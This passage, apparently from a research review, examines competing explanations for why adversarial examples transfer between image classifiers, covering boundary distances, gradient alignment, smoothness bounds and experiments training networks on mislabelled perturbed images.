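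Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and varied the width of a ResNet-18. When the network was barely wide enough to fit the training set, its decision regions broke into many fragments that changed from seed to seed. At the standard width, it fitted almost all the wrong labels too, yet its regions were smooth and reproducible again. So overfitting does not always make boundaries differ. But every run used the same wrong labels, and networks trained on different wrong labels might agree less.

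### Tilted boundaries or shared features

Adversarial examples are likely to transfer between models whose decision boundaries are close together, if the perturbation budget is large enough to go past both boundaries. But the distances don't explain why separate training runs put the boundaries in similar places. The XOR pixels also show that models can be accurate and vulnerable without having similar boundaries.

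Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, object that adversarial examples transfer even from inaccurate surrogates, whose boundaries cannot be much like the target's. This is a fair objection to the claim that the boundaries are similar in general, but it is weaker against the claim based on measured distances, which requires only that the target's boundary lie within the perturbation budget along the surrogate's adversarial direction. A surrogate that misclassifies many images can still supply such directions.

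Their alternative multiplies two parts. One part, f_b, separates the classes, and the other depends on the distance d(x, G) between an input and the approximate shape G of the data that the model has learned:

f(x) = f_b(x) · (r − d(x, G)) / (r + d(x, G))

Once an input is more than r away from G, the second part turns negative and the predicted class reverses, however accurate f_b is. A perturbation that moves an input farther from G than both models' values of r can therefore transfer from a poor surrogate. But if G is a thin, low-dimensional surface, almost any random step leads away from it, so random noise should fool the models about as easily as an attack does. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundary is much closer in adversarial directions than in random ones. A more complicated G might avoid this problem.

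Boundary tilting and shared features are harder to tell apart, because a tilt that improves accuracy is also a response to a non-robust feature. The two explanations imply different things about tilts that don't help to predict the label. If overfitting causes the tilt, boundaries should be close in directions where the data barely vary, including uninformative ones, whereas shared features should make them close only along patterns that help to predict the label.

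Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, made roughly this measurement on single networks. They split images into wave patterns from coarse to fine and, for each level of fineness, found the shortest perturbation made only of those patterns that changed the label. The boundary was close along coarse patterns and distant along fine ones on MNIST and ImageNet, while the distances were more even on CIFAR-10. They then swapped the coarse and fine patterns in the images and trained new networks on them. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short and long distances largely swapped too, so the architecture alone cannot have caused them.

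Natural images vary least in their fine patterns, so if decision boundaries generally tended to tilt along low-variance directions, we would expect the opposite of the MNIST and ImageNet results. But the test is imprecise, because a band of coarse patterns can still contain low-variance directions, such as the rarely used pixels at the edge of a digit.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images became almost insensitive to fine patterns and still classified 89.7% of the ordinary test images correctly. A tilt in the decision boundary would not have lowered training accuracy, but none appeared. However, training is also unlikely to build up a response to patterns that never occur, so the feature account can easily explain this result.

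Adversarial training increased the distances most along fine patterns, although the perturbations used in training were mostly coarse. This fits the conjecture about tilts in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. It also fits the feature account if the network has stopped using fine patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse.

A sharper experiment would replace the fine patterns in the training data with faint noise unrelated to the labels, drawn separately for each of two networks. It would then measure minimum and inter-boundary distances along the directions the noise spans. If overfitting tilts the boundaries, each network would have a close boundary there, but in a different direction. If shared features are the cause, both boundaries would be far away. If both were close in the same direction, neither explanation would fit, and the common cause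 would probably be the architecture or the training method.

The closest existing result comes from an artificial dataset that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built, with one informative direction and 99 directions of pure noise. The distance to the network's boundary was typically 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace of the noise. This favours the features explanation over the tilting explanation, but with 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions, the network had little opportunity to overfit, and there was no second network to compare it with.

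## Gradient alignment between surrogate and target

The gradient-alignment account is an attempt to predict transfer from only the gradients of the two models' losses at the original image. This requires much less information than finding where the two decision boundaries lie along a line, which takes a search along that line.

### The first-order formula

Let g be the target's input gradient at an image x, and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small enough perturbation r, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

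L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r·g

An attacker who treats the surrogate's loss as linear too, and has an ℓ2 budget of ε, moves the full distance along the surrogate's gradient. The perturbation is then r = ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖, which gives:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. In a direct attack on the target, θ is zero and the rise is ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer.

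For example, suppose two targets both give an image a score of 1.5 in favour of the correct class, and a score below zero is an error. If the loss is the negative of the score, as in the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, an attack must raise the loss by more than 1.5 to cause an error. Target A's gradient has length 3 and a cosine of 0.3 with the surrogate's gradient. Target B's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. With a budget of 2, the surrogate's perturbation raises A's loss by 1.8 and B's by 1.2, so it fools A but not B, although B is twice as well aligned. Direct attacks with the same budget would raise the losses by 6 and 2, so A is fooled because it is more sensitive to attacks in general.

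Gradient length alone is a poor measure of sensitivity, because multiplying all of A's scores by ten would make its gradient ten times longer without changing any predicted label. Dividing the score by the gradient length is more useful, because it estimates the distance to the boundary as 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Dividing that distance by the cosine gives the length a transferred perturbation needs to reach the boundary, about 1.7 for A and 2.5 for B.

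FGSM needs a slightly different measure of alignment. A direct FGSM step raises the target's loss by ε Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the target's gradient at pixel i. A transferred step achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of that rise, where p is the share of Σ|gᵢ| in pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign. If p is 51%, the transferred step raises the loss by 2% as much as the direct step.

### Tests on digits and malware

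Demontis and colleagues relate transfer to three quantities:

- S is the size of the target's input gradient, which for an ℓ2 attack is ‖g‖.
- R is the gradient alignment, cos θ.
- V is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning its variance at a given image across surrogates trained on different samples from the same source.

V does not appear in the first-order formula, which ignores peaks peculiar to one surrogate.

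They trained targets on 5,900 MNIST 8s and 9s and surrogates on another 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models were linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each with strong and with weak regularisation. Random forests served only as targets. On the DREBIN malware data, the attack could add up to 30 features to an application but could not remove any.

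For every learning algorithm, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. Although the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the digit models, it was not the easiest to fool. One would expect this if different algorithms put their scores on different scales. Adversarial examples transferred less well from surrogates with a more variable loss.

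Gradient alignment correlated with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target. This is almost true by definition, because for two linear models both perturbations are rescaled gradients, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values.

A more demanding test divided the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a direct attack. On the digits, with a budget of 1, this ratio also had a statistically significant correlation with alignment. This is real support for the account, because the formula predicts changes in loss, which need not carry over to error rates. But the budget was small, most of the algorithms were linear, and the pairs reused the same ten kinds of model, so they are not independent.

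Random forests, like single decision trees, have an input gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the formula predicts no transfer to them. Yet small perturbations from most of the other models fooled them on the digits, which shows that transfer does not require aligned gradients. In one tree, a node classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise, and the attack changed the classification from 9 to 8 by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on DREBIN, where the attack changes only a few features.

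### High transfer with nearly perpendicular gradients

The ImageNet results look worse for the account. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The targeted attacks used one wrong class per image, chosen to be far in meaning from the correct one. The perturbations in the table have a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

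| Perturbation | What counts as success | On the surrogate | On the other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 100 steps | Any error | 100% | 61–95% |
| Untargeted, one gradient step | Any error | 95–99% | 75–93% |
| Gaussian noise | Any error | Not applicable | 14–33% |
| Targeted, 100 steps | The chosen class | 100% | 0–4% |
| Targeted, one gradient step | The chosen class | 1% | 0–2% |

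Untargeted examples transferred widely, well above the noise floor, but targeted ones almost never did. Increasing the size of the targeted perturbations to about 31 raised the best transfer rate to only 5%.

The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradients are almost orthogonal, and that the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for smaller datasets does not hold on ImageNet.

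They then examined the decision boundaries around one photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane through the image with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. Each of the five networks recognised the fish only in a central region of the plane, and the edges of these regions lay close together, which resembles the small gaps between boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues measured on MNIST. Every network's boundary was nearer to the image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. However, one plane through one photograph is weak evidence.

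The plots also suggest why targeted attacks fail. Depending on the network, the plane contained 9 to 21 of the 1,000 classes. A single gradient step can reach few classes, so it usually misses the chosen one even on the surrogate. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct class's region, but a targeted one must also reach a region that the second network assigns to the chosen class.

The networks did share some information about classes. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted example from VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13–40% of the time. Some agreement is expected because "jigsaw puzzle" was a common wrong answer for all five networks, but the published frequencies of the most common labels imply only about 1–2% agreement if the wrong labels did not depend on the image. The paper reports no baseline for agreement on noisy copies of the photographs.

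### How small is a cosine of 0.02?

Whether a cosine of 0.02 is small depends on the number of dimensions, n. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) calculates how large the cosine between two random unit vectors typically is. It rotates the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

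A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.01 is about four standard deviations above zero, and 0.04 is more than fifteen. The published figures are also averages over images, and if they cover all 100 images and the images are independent, the standard error is only about 0.00026. The gradients are therefore clearly related, even though they are nearly perpendicular.

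Random vectors are a lenient baseline, because real gradients do not spread evenly over all directions. If they effectively occupied only 1,500 dimensions, unrelated gradients would typically have cosines of about ±0.026, and the average over 100 images would still be within a few thousandths of zero. Comparing one network's gradient at one image with another network's gradient at a different image would measure the baseline directly, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

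### Is it enough to cause the errors?

A cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients can be far above chance and still too small for an attack to transfer. A root-mean-square change of 23.5 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 9,100. With cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, a single step of that length along the surrogate's gradient moves the image between 90 and 365 along the target's gradient. If the target's loss were linear, the step would fool the target whenever the target's decision boundary lay within that distance.

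The paper's smallest perturbations, with lengths of about 470 to 600, fooled the networks they were computed on every time, which gives a rough idea of where the boundaries are. But the search was not for the shortest perturbation, so the nearest boundary could be much closer. The first-order formula could therefore explain transfer at the larger budget, but only if typical boundaries are much closer than the distances these attacks used.

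Comparing surrogates provides another check. Each column of the next table is for a single target, either ResNet-101 or ResNet-152, so the target's own sensitivity is constant within the column. The error rates are for single gradient steps.

| Surrogate | Cosine with ResNet-152 | Error on ResNet-152 | Cosine with ResNet-101 | Error on ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ResNet of the pair | 0.04 | 81% | 0.04 | 87% |
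| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 75% | 0.03 | 81% |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 80% | 0.02 | 84% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 75% | 0.01 | 75% |

According to the formula, quadrupling the cosine has the same effect as quadrupling the budget. In this comparison, a fourfold higher cosine comes with only 6 to 12 percentage points more error, and VGG-16 beats ResNet-50 on both targets despite its lower cosine. With 100 images, differences of a few points could be chance. The large budget also leaves few images for a better-aligned surrogate to fool. These results are therefore weak evidence against the account, and the same comparison at a smaller budget would be more informative.

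The errors caused by Gaussian noise are a further reason for doubt. Noise of about the same total length typically moves an image only about 24 along any one direction and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, yet it caused errors on 14–33% of the images. Either many decision boundaries lie extremely close to the images, or many of the errors at this budget come from effects that the slope at the original image does not capture.

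### What one gradient misses over a long step

The rise in the target's loss is exactly ε times the average of ‖g‖ cos θ along the path, where g is the target's gradient at each point and θ is its angle to the direction of travel. The first-order formula replaces this average with the value at the starting image. However, a gradient that is almost perpendicular to the path at the start may turn towards it later.

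Liu and colleagues found several signs of such changes. In the anemone fish plots, moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient led to the decision boundary much sooner than moving in a random direction, although it should have made the network more confident in the correct label. Moving either way along the gradient was therefore harmful, which is impossible with a linear loss. On another image, ResNet-152's prediction switched between wrong and right several times as the step along VGG-16's gradient grew.

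The plots also show a small hole, close to the image, in the region that VGG-16 classifies correctly. The other four networks lack this hole. A short perturbation can land in such a hole and fool VGG-16 alone. The smallest perturbations in the study caused at most 16% error on other networks, but this was still more than the error caused by noise about four times as large.

Liu and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples transferred more often when they were optimised against several networks at once. When examples were optimised against four of five networks together, the fifth assigned the attacker's chosen class to 11–46% of the images. With a single surrogate and a similar perturbation size, the rate was 0–5%.

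Judging by the gradients at the original image, the improvement should be much smaller. Suppose all five gradients have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.02. The sum of four of them has a cosine of about 0.04 with the fifth, so combining the surrogates only doubles the alignment. These cosines are for the untargeted loss, and the targeted ones could differ. But a single targeted step along the combined gradient reached the chosen class at most 1% of the time. The hundred-step search must have found directions that the networks share but that barely appear in their gradients at the original image.

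### Why smoothness matters

*TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members do not share adversarial examples, states the smoothness assumption that the alignment account needs. It calls a model β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance moved, so a linear loss has a β of zero.

For a β-smooth target, the error in the first-order formula is at most βε²/2. The predicted rise, ε‖g‖ cos θ, is guaranteed to exceed this error only when ε is below 2‖g‖ cos θ/β. At a cosine of 0.02, this limit on ε is a fiftieth of the limit for a direct attack, where the cosine is 1. The formula is therefore least reliable for poorly aligned pairs, such as the ImageNet networks.

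*TRS* also proves an upper limit on the probability that a targeted example transfers:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓₘᵢₙ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here, S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and no longer Demontis and colleagues' gradient size. ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and B is the maximum length of either gradient. ℓₘᵢₙ is the lowest loss that either model gives to the attacker's chosen class on any unaltered image. The limit holds only when the denominator is positive.

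The square root arises because a transferable perturbation has to work on both models. The direction best aligned with both gradients bisects the angle between them. Its cosine with each gradient is √((1 + S)/2), which is 1 for identical gradients and 0.71 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose both average losses are 0.05, ℓₘᵢₙ is 4 and εB is 1. If both losses are linear, the limit is 5.0% for identical gradients and 4.4% for perpendicular ones. If βε² is 1.8, the limits rise to 50% and 20%. If βε² is 2.3, the formula gives no limit, even for perpendicular gradients. The formula does not strictly apply to ordinary networks of rectified linear units at any budget, because their gradients jump between linear regions, so no finite β describes them.

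*TRS* illustrates how this can happen with two jagged boundaries that run side by side, arbitrarily close together, yet are perpendicular to each other at almost every point. This would reconcile the ImageNet results, because each gradient depends on the direction of a single jag, while a long perturbation crosses both boundaries regardless. It is only a possible explanation. If it is right, gradients averaged over a neighbourhood should be much better aligned, but none of these studies compared averaged gradients.

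A companion theorem gives a lower bound on the transfer rate, which rises with the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients across all inputs. Even if both models are error-free and the attack always fools the surrogate, the bound is normally above zero only when that cosine exceeds 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't help explain transfer between networks whose average cosine is 0.04 or less.

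The paper's experiments penalised alignment directly. One set of ensembles penalised only the absolute cosine between members' gradients. Others also penalised gradient length, either at each training image or at the worst point near it. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy under direct attack with ℓ∞ budgets.

| Penalty during training | MNIST, FGSM at 0.1 | MNIST, PGD at 0.1 | CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.02 | CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.01 |
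|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine, and gradient length at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Cosine, and greatest gradient length nearby | 95.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the cosine penalty alone gave the best accuracy against a single-step attack but zero accuracy against PGD, even at half the budget. This fits the idea that the penalty changed the gradients at the images without making the models differ at points farther away. However, these figures measure the robustness of whole ensembles, which is only indirect evidence about transfer between their members. *TRS* measured transfer between members for the method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, which has a similar cosine penalty, and found that transfer stayed high.

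The paper attributes the full method's success to smoothness, but the penalty meant to produce smoothness acts on gradient length. Shorter gradients make a model less sensitive to every attack, transferred or direct, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a smoother loss from that of a smaller ‖g‖ in the first-order formula.

### Cause or description?

For very small perturbations, saying that the surrogate's and target's gradients align is nearly the same as saying that adversarial examples transfer between them. The alignment account also predicts how much the target's loss will rise, but it doesn't explain why the gradients align.

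BenShmuel found that alignment can appear before the networks have learned to classify anything. In one experiment, two fully connected networks started from independent random weights and trained on different batches of cat and dog photographs. The average angle between their adversarial directions fell from nearly 90 degrees to below 40 after one training step, when both networks still had 50% accuracy.

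The gradients align partly because of how training updates the weights. The first update to a unit's weights is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and sums over different batches of photographs are probably similar. BenShmuel measured an average angle of 74 to 76 degrees between the two networks' updates, compared with about 89 expected by chance. If the learning rate is high enough, these updates outweigh the random starting weights, and both networks become sensitive to input changes in similar directions.

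This is a smaller effect than shared errors. BenShmuel converted every angle above 90 degrees to its supplement, so some of the "aligned" pairs had opposite gradients. In those pairs, a perturbation that harmed one network would have helped the other. Still, the result means that a high cosine alone is not evidence that two models have learned the same predictive patterns. The learning rate may also have a lasting effect. Convolutional networks trained at two rates reached about the same accuracy but had very different angles between their adversarial directions, though the learning rate could have caused this in other ways.

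The evidence supports treating gradient alignment as a measurement that the other accounts have to explain. It predicts transfer well for simple models and small perturbations. On ImageNet it is at best part of the mechanism, since even networks with nearly perpendicular gradients have decision boundaries close enough together for large perturbations to cross both. Linear behaviour, shared fragile patterns or the training procedure could each be the reason the boundaries are so close, and the cosine alone is not enough to determine which.

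## Training new models on mislabelled adversarial examples

If separately trained networks rely on the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that pushes one network towards "cat" should contain something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats. Another network should then be able to learn about cats from such perturbations, even when no picture with that label shows one. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

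1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a class t to aim at.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the ResNet-50 output t.
4. Label the altered image t and discard its original label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The perturbation budget allows a typical change of only about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value, so the new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. If the perturbations were specific to the original ResNet-50, the new network should do no better than chance (10%).

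### Random and shifted labels

In the random-label version, t is equally likely to be any of the ten classes. About one label in ten is correct by chance, but what a person sees in a picture gives no information about its label. In the shifted-label version, t is always the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat has the label "deer". A network could fit this training set by recognising the visible animals and giving them the wrong names, but it would then get almost every clean test image wrong.

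The shifted version is stricter because PGD may leak a faint trace of class t's robust features into the image along with the fragile ones. With random labels, the visible features don't predict the label, so the new network could learn from that trace. Ilyas and colleagues cite a comment by Gabriel Goh, who found that leaked robust features alone give a small amount of test accuracy. With shifted labels, the visible robust features point strongly to the wrong answer, and a faint trace is unlikely to outweigh them.

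A linear example makes the difference exact. Suppose two classes, labelled +1 and −1, have mean images μ and −μ, and the surrogate is linear with a weight vector w of length one. An image x with the new label t becomes x′ = x + εtw. A very simple learner multiplies each image by its label and uses the average as its own weights:

- Random labels: average of t·x′ = εw
- Swapped labels (t = −y): average of t·x′ = εw − μ

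With random labels, the visible content cancels out and the learner recovers the surrogate's weights. With swapped labels, the learner puts the clean class means on the correct sides only if ε cos θ is greater than the length of μ, where θ is the angle between w and μ. No surrogate can meet this condition if ε is 0.5 and μ has length 2. To pass the stricter test with swapped labels, a learner must give faint patterns more weight than their size alone would justify. The best linear classifier in the earlier two-measurement example does this by dividing each difference in means by the variance.

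### Results and replications

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Springer and colleagues used a fixed permutation of the classes for their shifted labels.

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | Springer and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
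|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 46.8% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 21.9% | 33.4% |

All six results on perturbed images are well above chance, so the basic finding has held up, but the size of the effect is less certain. The 2026 replication nearly matches the original on random labels but is 10 points lower on shifted ones, and the 2021 figure for shifted labels is half the original. Ilyas and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, batch size and data augmentation for each training set, which may explain part of the gap.

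The random-label network scored 55% and the shifted-label network 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images collected separately, so the results do not depend on one test set. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

As a control, they repeated both versions with an adversarially trained surrogate, whose predictions seldom change under perturbations within a budget of 0.5. The random-label network then scored 25.2%, which suggests that leakage could account for some of the 63.3%. The shifted-label network scored 5.8%. It had learned the visible objects under the wrong labels, and it assigned 65.5% of the clean test images to the next class in the list, compared with 16.2% when the ordinary surrogate was used.

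These results are hard to reconcile with the overfitting version of the boundary account. If the perturbations mainly followed a tilt found only in the surrogate's boundary, along a direction in which photographs hardly vary, that direction would predict the label almost perfectly in the new training set. The new network would probably rely on it and then fail on clean images, where the direction is unrelated to the label. This argument applies to the perturbations as a group, so some of them may still contain no useful pattern. Researchers can also deliberately construct perturbations from which a new network learns almost nothing.

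### Architectures that learn more are fooled more

The accuracy figures alone do not show that learnable patterns cause transfer. A new network can learn a pattern when the training set contains little else to learn, while a network trained on ordinary images might not use it.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on adversarial examples made with one ResNet-50 and given shifted labels. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations, measured by their accuracy on clean images, were also fooled more often. The same relationship appeared with targeted examples, so general damage to the images is unlikely to explain it.

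The feature account predicted this relationship, but five points are too few to establish how strong it is. A correlation over five independent points must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.42 to above 0.99. Perfect agreement between the two rankings would occur by chance once in 120 tries. The targeted version uses the same five architectures, so it does not add five new points.

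All the perturbations came from one surrogate, a ResNet-50. Some architectures may respond more to faint patterns of any kind, which would make them both better at learning from the mislabelled examples and easier to fool. Repeating the experiment with several surrogates would help to distinguish this general sensitivity from a specific overlap with the patterns the ResNet-50 uses. If overlap matters, the ranking of the architectures should change with the surrogate.

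### The same mistake or a different one

The feature account also predicts that two networks will often give the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured how often this happens. They counted only images that both networks originally classified correctly and that fooled the surrogate after the attack. The target then either gives the right answer, repeats the surrogate's wrong answer (a "same mistake") or gives another wrong answer (a "different mistake").

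Waseda and colleagues used three ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and STL-10 (larger photographs). Most transferred errors were same mistakes, in which both networks predicted the same wrong class. Across pairs of networks, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, but much of that is expected because same mistakes make up most of the total. Same mistakes also became more common as the distance between the two networks' decision boundaries shrank, with correlations stronger than −0.90, and this finding is less circular. They measured that distance along the surrogate's gradient, much as Tramèr and colleagues did.

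With only ten classes, two models can easily agree on a wrong answer by chance, so Waseda and colleagues also used photographs of 100 types of aircraft, where a random wrong answer would match about 1% of the time. With targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, 6.0% to 9.8% of a VGG-16's errors were the same wrong answer as the ResNet-18's. Untargeted attacks produced higher agreement, but some of it could come from ordinary confusion between aircraft that look alike.

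Even very similar networks made different mistakes. On STL-10, single-step targeted attacks caused different mistakes at a rate of around 20% between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations increased the rate of same mistakes, and either increased the rate of different mistakes or left it about constant.

Waseda and colleagues use fragile patterns to explain why two networks fooled by the same picture can make either the same mistake or different ones. An altered picture of a cat might contain one pattern typical of dogs and another typical of frogs. Two networks that both rely mainly on the dog pattern will make the same mistake. If one of them relies more on the frog pattern, they will make different mistakes.

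To test this, they perturbed each image to push one network towards a random class Y1 and a second network towards another random class Y2. This succeeded for more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then made two training sets from the same altered images, one labelled Y1 and the other Y2, and trained new networks on each. The table gives the new networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Networks attacked | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
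|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Y1) and VGG-16 (Y2) | Y1 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 (Y1) and VGG-16 (Y2) | Y2 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s, same starting weights | Y1 | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s, same starting weights | Y2 | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Waseda and colleagues conclude that one image can contain useful patterns from two wrong classes. Seven of the eight results support this. The exception is the ResNet-18 that scored 10.2%, practically chance, although a VGG-16 trained on the same images reached 71.0%. The images clearly contained useful patterns, so either the ResNet-18's training run failed or it could not use patterns aimed at a VGG-16, which would fit the feature account's claim that architectures differ in what they can learn. A failed run seems more likely, because on STL-10 a ResNet-18 reached 53.7% in the corresponding test, close to the VGG-16's 56.0%.

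The experiment shows that different mistakes can arise this way, but not that they usually do, because the attack deliberately put both patterns into the image. In ordinary transfer, the attacker uses only the surrogate, and the second network's wrong answer is unplanned. A closer test would be to collect examples that caused different mistakes by accident, label them with the second network's answer and train a new model on them. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether some mistakes have another cause.

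They also predicted that attacking several networks at once would favour patterns the networks share. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 alone with attacks on a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, using a VGG-16 as the target model.

| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails on the ResNet-18 | 414 | 1,988 |
| Fools the ResNet-18 only | 3,910 | 1,954 |
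| Different mistake on the VGG-16 | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake on the VGG-16 | 426 | 842 |

Same mistakes nearly doubled, as predicted. The fall in different mistakes is less convincing, because the joint attack fooled the ResNet-18 on far fewer images. Among the images that fooled it, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%, and same mistakes rose from 9.3% to 28.0%.

Shared mistakes between models cannot confirm the feature account on their own. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted them from linear behaviour, and models with similar boundaries between the wrong classes would also make them. The training results add evidence that the images contain patterns typical of the wrong class.

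### Learning without labels

A pattern that predicts labels may be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that real features should be useful under several kinds of training, and they tried three that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of one image similarly. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they trained a linear classifier to predict labels from the network's internal representation.

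They used the rebuilding method described earlier instead of mislabelled adversarial examples. This method adjusts unrelated images to match a network's response to the originals. An adversarially trained network produced a "robust" set, and an ordinary network produced a "non-robust" set whose images still looked like the unrelated ones. The table gives clean CIFAR-10 accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy that the same kind of training reached on ordinary images.

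| Kind of training | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. A defender of the feature account can reply that the result is expected. Training a network to fill in patches or remove noise mostly rewards it for representing what is large and visible, so a faint pattern has little effect on either task, even if it predicts the label well. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it predicts the label, so the experiment does not contradict them. But it is evidence against the broader suggestion that any good model of the images would pick up the same fragile patterns.

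Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained in different ways. The most informative comparison is between a supervised and a contrastive network, because both were ResNet-50s. The masked-image and diffusion networks differed in architecture as well as training, which could have reduced transfer to and from them.

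Strong resistance to all attacks probably does not explain the poor transfer. In a related experiment, direct attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of every kind of network trained on ordinary images to below 4%. The networks were vulnerable, but apparently in different directions. This fits a narrower version of the feature account, in which transfer depends on the patterns that a particular training objective rewards. It is harder to explain by architecture alone, which also weakens the idea that near-linear components are enough for networks to share adversarial examples.

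Li and colleagues also challenge the earlier finding that ordinary training on the robust set produces a fairly robust network. In their version of the experiment, accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 15.7% with PGD but 3.7% with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. This gap weakens the evidence that changing the data alone can remove vulnerability. The mislabelled-data results do not depend on that finding, because they are accuracies on clean images.

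### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns a person would recognise, rather than the unrelated statistical quirks that the term "non-robust" suggests. They call such features entangled. For example, the texture of a dog's nose might be easy to alter with a faint perturbation and still be part of what makes the animal look like a dog.

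In one experiment, networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples classified images rebuilt from the representation of an adversarially trained network. Only robust features should predict the label in these images, so if fragile and robust features were unrelated, a network that had learned only fragile ones should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained on random labels scored 21–23% and the one trained on permuted labels scored 11–14%, depending on how robust the adversarially trained network was. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the permuted-label network scored 22–24%.

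The CIFAR-10 results for permuted labels are only slightly above chance, but Springer and colleagues argue that they would be below chance without entanglement, since any robust features this network had learned would point to the wrong class. This argument assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate fragile patterns, but work by Crawford and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They trained a network on a robust set, found that its features resembled those of an ordinary network, and inferred that robust sets still contain non-robust features. They see this as support for entanglement, but it could also mean that the networks of Springer and colleagues recognised leftover fragile patterns.

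If entanglement is common, it would help explain why transfer is incomplete. A dog has many small parts that predict "dog" about equally well, and two networks may rely on different ones. Springer and colleagues infer that a slightly robust surrogate should produce examples that transfer better, because it responds more to the larger patterns that all networks use.

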